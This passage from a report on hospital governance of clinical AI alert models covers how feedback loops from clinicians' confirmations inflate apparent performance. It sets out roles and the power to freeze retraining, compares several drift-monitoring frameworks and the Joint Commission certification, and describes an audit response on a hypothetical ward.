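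There are also reasons to doubt that academic centres should get lighter rules. The feedback loop works the same way whoever built the model, and a single hospital has fewer events from which to detect it than a company with many customers. Expertise does not guarantee monitoring, as the informatics officer quoted earlier recalled that their centre had monitored nothing five years before. The team that builds a model may also judge its updates, with no outsider to ask whether the labels are independent.

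The boundary of the lighter rules would also be hard to draw. An academic centre might share its model with affiliated community hospitals, where staff respond to alerts differently and nobody has time for audits. A company might develop a product with an academic partner to avoid a full application. Limiting the lighter rules to the hospital that trained the model would reduce both risks, but smaller hospitals would then depend on commercial products or on models they are even less able to check.

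## Assigning responsibility inside the hospital

Whether or not a regulator has reviewed a model, someone at the hospital has to notice when it is drifting and stop it from learning. On the hypothetical ward, the evidence is split between the data team, the nurses and the vendor, and the vendor may be the only one who knows what data the latest version learned from.

### Who does what

The division of work proposed below builds on the practice, described earlier, of assigning each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. It adds one person who is accountable for the whole tool.

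| Role | Regular duty | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner, with a deputy | Keeps the monitoring plan, approves each release and answers for the tool's effect on patients | Freeze learning at once, without asking anyone |
| Clinical lead, a senior doctor or nurse on the ward | Judges whether errors matter to patients and explains changes in how staff respond | Switch off the alerts and change the ward's instructions |
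| Data team | Runs the dashboard, draws the random samples and keeps the version records | Stop a scheduled retraining and withhold labels |
| Vendor | Gives notice of every change, reports what each version learned from and keeps old versions available | Stop a faulty version at all its customers, but not release a new one here without the owner's consent |
| Safety committee | Reviews incidents and decides when learning may resume | Overrule the owner, withdraw the tool and pay for chart reviews |
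| Clinicians who respond to alerts | Examine the patient before confirming, and give a reason for dismissing | Overrule any alert, and report problems directly to the committee |

Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, suggest a different split, in which data scientists lead on model design and automated surveillance, while clinicians, informaticians and IT staff watch for planned changes and follow up complaints. With a feedback loop, each group could then see only part of the evidence. The owner should therefore bring both groups together regularly to review the same figures, especially the share of false alerts that staff confirm.

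### The power to freeze learning or switch the tool off

Freezing learning means leaving the model's parameters and alert threshold unchanged. The ward still gets alerts and the hospital still stores clinicians' responses, but those responses don't enter a training set. The freeze has to include the threshold because resetting it on altered labels can also raise the false positive rate.

A short freeze does patients little harm, since they keep the same alerts, so the owner should be able to order one at any hour. Switching off the alerts does more harm because, at effective intervention rates of 10% to 25%, the invented ward would lose the chance to prevent three to eight deteriorations every two weeks. The clinical lead should decide whether to switch off the alerts, and the ward needs a fallback, such as more frequent routine observations. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring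 AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) recommends that institutions decide in advance how they will work while someone investigates a failing model.

If a model learns continuously, freezing it at its current parameters may preserve the damage drift has already done. The system should save copies of the model at regular intervals so that the owner can restore the last one that passed a blinded audit.

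One person should be able to stop the system's learning, but restarting it should require several people. The committee should make that decision because the system's owner may be under pressure to deliver the next version.

### Records that connect patients to versions

After a freeze, the data team has to find out which patients' records were used to train the current version and which other versions were trained on the same records. A list of version numbers and release dates is not enough for this.

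The table shows a fuller entry for version 3 of the ward alert. The example assumes that staff confirm every correct alert and a quarter of the false ones, and that each version learns from the previous year's records. It also assumes that treatment prevents no events and that the scores follow the same bell curves as before.

| Item | Entry for version 3 |
|---|---|
| In use | From the start of year 3 |
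| Model | Saved parameters, alert threshold and data-processing code |
| Training records | A fixed list of the 10,000 stays from year 2, with the labels as they stood at training |
| Exposure | About 3,000 of these stays had a live alert, all from version 2 |
| Source of the event labels | About 1,380 confirmed alerts and 160 events without an alert |
| Tests | Results for versions 1, 2 and 3 on the same reference set |
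| Approval | Names of the owner and clinical lead, date and reasons |

Nine in ten event labels came from clinicians' clicks while the alert was on screen, which should have worried whoever approved this version.

A vendor that trains on several hospitals' data should keep such an entry for each hospital. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) warn in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* that versions multiply and become harder to trace when hospitals adapt a shared model locally.

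Incident reports also need to record the model's version and whether it gave an alert. Karraz and Shahin (2026) point out in *MDEF-AI* that when both a model and the staff miss a patient, the incident report describes a clinician's omission and doesn't mention the model.

### What the frameworks would do about a feedback loop

One case is enough to compare five recent frameworks. By version 3 of the ward alert, the actual false positive rate has reached 25%, but the hospital's records still show 20% because the team resets the threshold using labels that include false confirmations.

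The frameworks approach maintenance in different ways:

- Davis and colleagues describe four approaches. *Preventive* work designs models that resist change or learn continuously. *Preemptive* work prepares for known changes, such as a new coding system. *Responsive* work monitors performance and updates the model when it falls. *Reactive* work follows up users' complaints.
- Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the consensus of a working group hosted by the UK regulator, the MHRA. The framework, whose authors include researchers at Brunel University of London, grades drift by velocity, magnitude, cause and impact.
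- Karraz and Shahin describe three loops through which a tool's use changes clinicians' trust, the organisation and clinicians' skills, and propose a way to interrupt each.
- Al-Horani and Tadesse set numerical triggers and three levels of alarm: yellow to investigate, orange to recalibrate and red to return to an earlier version.
- Brady and colleagues, writing for five radiology societies, want hospitals to re-evaluate every tool at least once a year. They make robust continuous monitoring a condition for any tool that learns continuously.

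Most of these would miss the ward's problem if the hospital applied them to its own labels. Al-Horani and Tadesse call for a review when AUC falls by more than 5%, but copied labels raise it. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest starting a diagnosis by asking whether performance has deteriorated, but the ward's records would show that it had not. Brady and colleagues accept the radiologist's final report as a substitute for the true answer in continuous monitoring, but a radiologist who saw the AI's output may have agreed with its mistake. They acknowledge that such labels may be weaker than those from the original validation.

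Complaints might not help either. The ward gets about nine more false alerts a week than it did with version 1, but few individual nurses would notice the increase, and those who confirm a false alert believe it is correct.

Rotalinti and colleagues say that an unexpected improvement also deserves scrutiny. The ward's apparent positive predictive value jumped after launch, so this rule could have led someone to check the labels two years earlier.

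A more serious weakness is that several of the frameworks treat retraining as a remedy. Al-Horani and Tadesse would retrain when the population stability index passes 0.2, and otherwise every 6 to 12 months on at least 5,000 patient encounters. Their calibration trigger might detect copied labels before the first retraining, but recalibrating on those labels would remove the warning. They list feedback-loop bias as a way a model can fail, and they place a human review before any decision. That review should establish where the labels came from.

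Karraz and Shahin include retraining among the benefits of their organisational loop, and would correct a faulty loop with mandatory surveillance and further refinement. On the ward, the organisational loop causes the damage. Davis and colleagues consider continuous learning a preventive measure, though they warn that it needs scrutiny. A diagram by Rotalinti and colleagues shows drift returning to zero after each intervention, but retraining the ward's model would reset only the recorded drift.

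Grading drift by speed and size could also lead to the wrong response. Rotalinti and colleagues would consider suspending a diagnostic or triage tool after a sudden, large drift, but would respond to a slow, small one with closer monitoring and planned recalibration. A rise of five percentage points over two releases is probably closer to the slow, small kind. But if a feedback loop is the cause, the hospital should freeze learning however slow the drift is.

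Karraz and Shahin offer the most useful proposals for the staff's side of the problem. They propose collecting feedback in a structured way that staff feel safe using, to keep trust in line with the tool's reliability. The ward could tell nurses which of the alerts they confirmed were false. Hospitals would track clinicians' competence over several years to detect a loss of skill. Karraz and Shahin also name "AI Omission Trust", the habit of treating the absence of an alert as reassurance, which resembles the neglect in Vaid and colleagues' simulations. In their sepsis example, the hospital measures how often staff recheck vital signs when the tool is silent.

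A hospital could combine the grading by Rotalinti and colleagues with Al-Horani and Tadesse's alarm levels. It would need to calculate both from blinded labels and replace automatic retraining with a freeze and an investigation.

### The Joint Commission guidance and certification

In the United States, the professional standard with the widest potential reach comes from Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's health systems. In June 2025, it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). Their first guidance, released on 17 September, includes recommendations on AI policies, local validation and monitoring, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. In *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance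 as non-binding and list safety event reporting among its principles.

On 1 June 2026, Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI to go with the guidance. The certification's standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. It applies to the organisation, not to any product. CHAI released governance playbooks the week before the launch, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) says the playbooks cover oversight committees, lifecycle management and vendor oversight, among other subjects.

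Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced on 29 July that it was the first system to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* lists the entry conditions, which include quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of AI safety events and, in a system with several healthcare organisations, a single body that manages AI.

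None of the five areas specifically covers retraining. A hospital could have committees, staff training and a dashboard and still train its model on nurses' confirmations, so it should also keep records of model versions and give someone the power to freeze learning.

### Whether any of this works

None of the five frameworks comes with evidence that hospitals using it catch drift sooner or harm fewer patients. Rotalinti et al. and Brady et al. report expert consensus. Karraz and Shahin call the relationships in their framework untested propositions, and Al-Horani and Tadesse leave validation to future research.

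The certification is too new to have produced results. In Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation’s 1st Healthcare AI Certification*, a consultancy that helped the first certified system says that certification took three weeks but that the underlying framework had been in use for four years. This suggests the certificate mostly recognised existing work.

Evidence on how many hospitals monitor their own models is patchy. Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check the diagnostic accuracy of their AI tools. The survey predates 2024 and is cited in a discussion of radiology, so we can't infer from it how many hospitals now check a ward alert. AI use has grown quickly since then. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,342 physicians, cited by Becker's Hospital Review, 81% used AI in clinical practice, up from 38% in 2023.

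A hospital can test its own arrangements. Al-Horani and Tadesse recommend stress tests that simulate, for example, a rapid fall in performance. To simulate a feedback loop, the data team could train a version of the system on old records with a quarter of the false alerts relabelled as events, then put it through the usual release checks without telling the people who run them. If it passes, the hospital has found a weakness in its checks without exposing patients to the faulty version.

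### Cost, small hospitals, vendor secrecy and nominal oversight

Brady and colleagues expect continuous monitoring to be too expensive for most institutions to develop themselves. Even the invented ward's blinded audit takes about 290 hours. But drift that raises the false positive rate from 20% to 25% adds 450 false alerts a year, which would take 225 hours of staff time if each took half an hour. A hospital that can't staff the audit can use a locked model and re-evaluate it every year, but it should not retrain the model on clinicians' responses.

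Small hospitals have few patient stays to audit as well as limited budgets. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year would have to review more than half of them to match the ward's audit of 587. Al-Horani and Tadesse suggest that hospitals with few resources start with manual audits and free software, and share cloud services, but they worry about a two-tier system in which only rich hospitals can monitor AI well. In *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission leaders say the certification is meant to work for small rural clinics too.

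Ten small hospitals that use the same version could each review 59 stays and pool the results. This would show whether the version is drifting, but not whether staff at one hospital have stopped checking patients. To find that out, each hospital could review its own confirmed alerts. If its staff behaved like those on the invented ward, it would have about 125 confirmed alerts a year, and two reviewers would need about 63 hours in total.

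To manage a feedback loop, a hospital needs to know which of its own records the vendor used, what share of the labels came from clinicians' responses, and how each version of the model compares with the original. Vendors may refuse to reveal how they train their models, but the hospital doesn't need the parameters or other customers' records. The contract should also give the hospital notice of updates and the right to refuse them. Brady and colleagues describe a breast-screening tool whose recall rate changed substantially after an update, so users had to recalibrate its threshold.

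Control over data gives a hospital some bargaining power. Hackensack Meridian's chief digital officer told TechTarget that its vendors may not use patients' data for their own benefit unless they show how sharing it would improve those patients' care. A hospital could reasonably require a vendor that wants to learn from clinicians' confirmations to provide version records in return. Small hospitals may have less success negotiating such terms, which is another reason to buy jointly.

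Human oversight may exist only on paper, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A nurse who confirms every alert provides no check on the model, and a committee that sees a dashboard with no warnings each month may never ask how the labels were made. Karraz and Shahin cite evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to record their own judgment before seeing its recommendation. This could help with alerts, but not with patients for whom the model issues no alert.

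Committees should therefore assess what oversight has changed by looking at how many false alerts staff rejected, which releases the owner refused and how long the last practice freeze took. They should not use these figures to discipline individual nurses. Staff who fear punishment for confirming a false alert may start dismissing real ones, which is a more dangerous label error.

### When the audit finds a false positive rate of 25%

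Three months after version 3 goes live on the invented ward, blinded reviewers finish auditing 587 randomly selected stays. The model flagged 132 of the 528 patients without an event, or 25% (95% confidence interval about 21% to 29%). Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 20%, which is the rate the dashboard still shows.

| When | Who tells whom | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | The data team calls the owner and the clinical lead | The owner freezes retraining, threshold resets and the transfer of labels to the vendor |
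| The same day | The owner tells the vendor and the committee; the clinical lead tells the ward | Staff examine every patient before confirming an alert |
| Within a week | The data team reports the likely cause to the committee | The owner returns the ward to version 1 if that version is at fault no more than before and still runs correctly |
| Within a month | The reviewers report to the committee | The committee decides what to correct and whom else to inform |

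The alerts stay on. The rise was gradual, and the lower threshold has probably raised sensitivity from 80% to about 84%. Returning to version 1 would spare the ward about 450 false alerts a year but miss about 40 more deteriorations, 10 of which staff might have prevented. If the committee prefers the lower threshold, it should choose it openly and apply it to version 1, since nobody chose that trade-off when version 3 went live.

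To find the cause, the data team runs versions 1 and 3 on the same 528 patients, using data from before each patient's first alert. If version 1 flags about 106 of them and version 3 flags 132, the updates are responsible. If both flag about 132, the patients or the inputs have changed, and returning to version 1 would not help.

Four groups of patients need a review:

- Doctors re-examine the roughly 25 patients who had an alert in the past three days, and stop any treatment that they no longer need.
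- Reviewers check whether the 132 patients with false alerts in the audit had unnecessary drugs, tests or transfers.
- They also read the charts of the nine or so patients in the audit who deteriorated without an alert, to see whether staff had taken the silence as reassurance.
- Finally, they review 200 random confirmed alerts from the year that trained version 3, without seeing the original response. If a quarter of false alerts became labels, about 78 of the 200 will be false. This takes about 100 hours.

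If a patient was harmed, the hospital tells the patient or family, and the owner and vendor check whether the law requires a report. The hospital can also warn others, for example through the patient-safety organisation ECRI. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reported in August that ECRI now accepts reports of AI-related risks from healthcare providers.

Learning stays frozen until the owner can show the committee that:

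1. the team has found the cause and ruled out a fault in the data feeds;
2. confirmations no longer count as event labels, and the team has corrected or excluded the false labels from both years of live use;
3. a new version, trained on the remaining records and those from before launch, has a false positive rate of about 20% in at least 528 independently labelled patients without an event, which would put the upper confidence limit near 23%;
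4. its sensitivity is no worse than version 1's, in a reference set with enough deteriorations to tell;
5. the vendor has confirmed that the change is within its regulatory permission.

The committee records its decision, and the owner and clinical lead both sign the release. The data team repeats the blinded audit three months later. If the owner cannot meet all five conditions, the ward keeps version 1 as a locked model.
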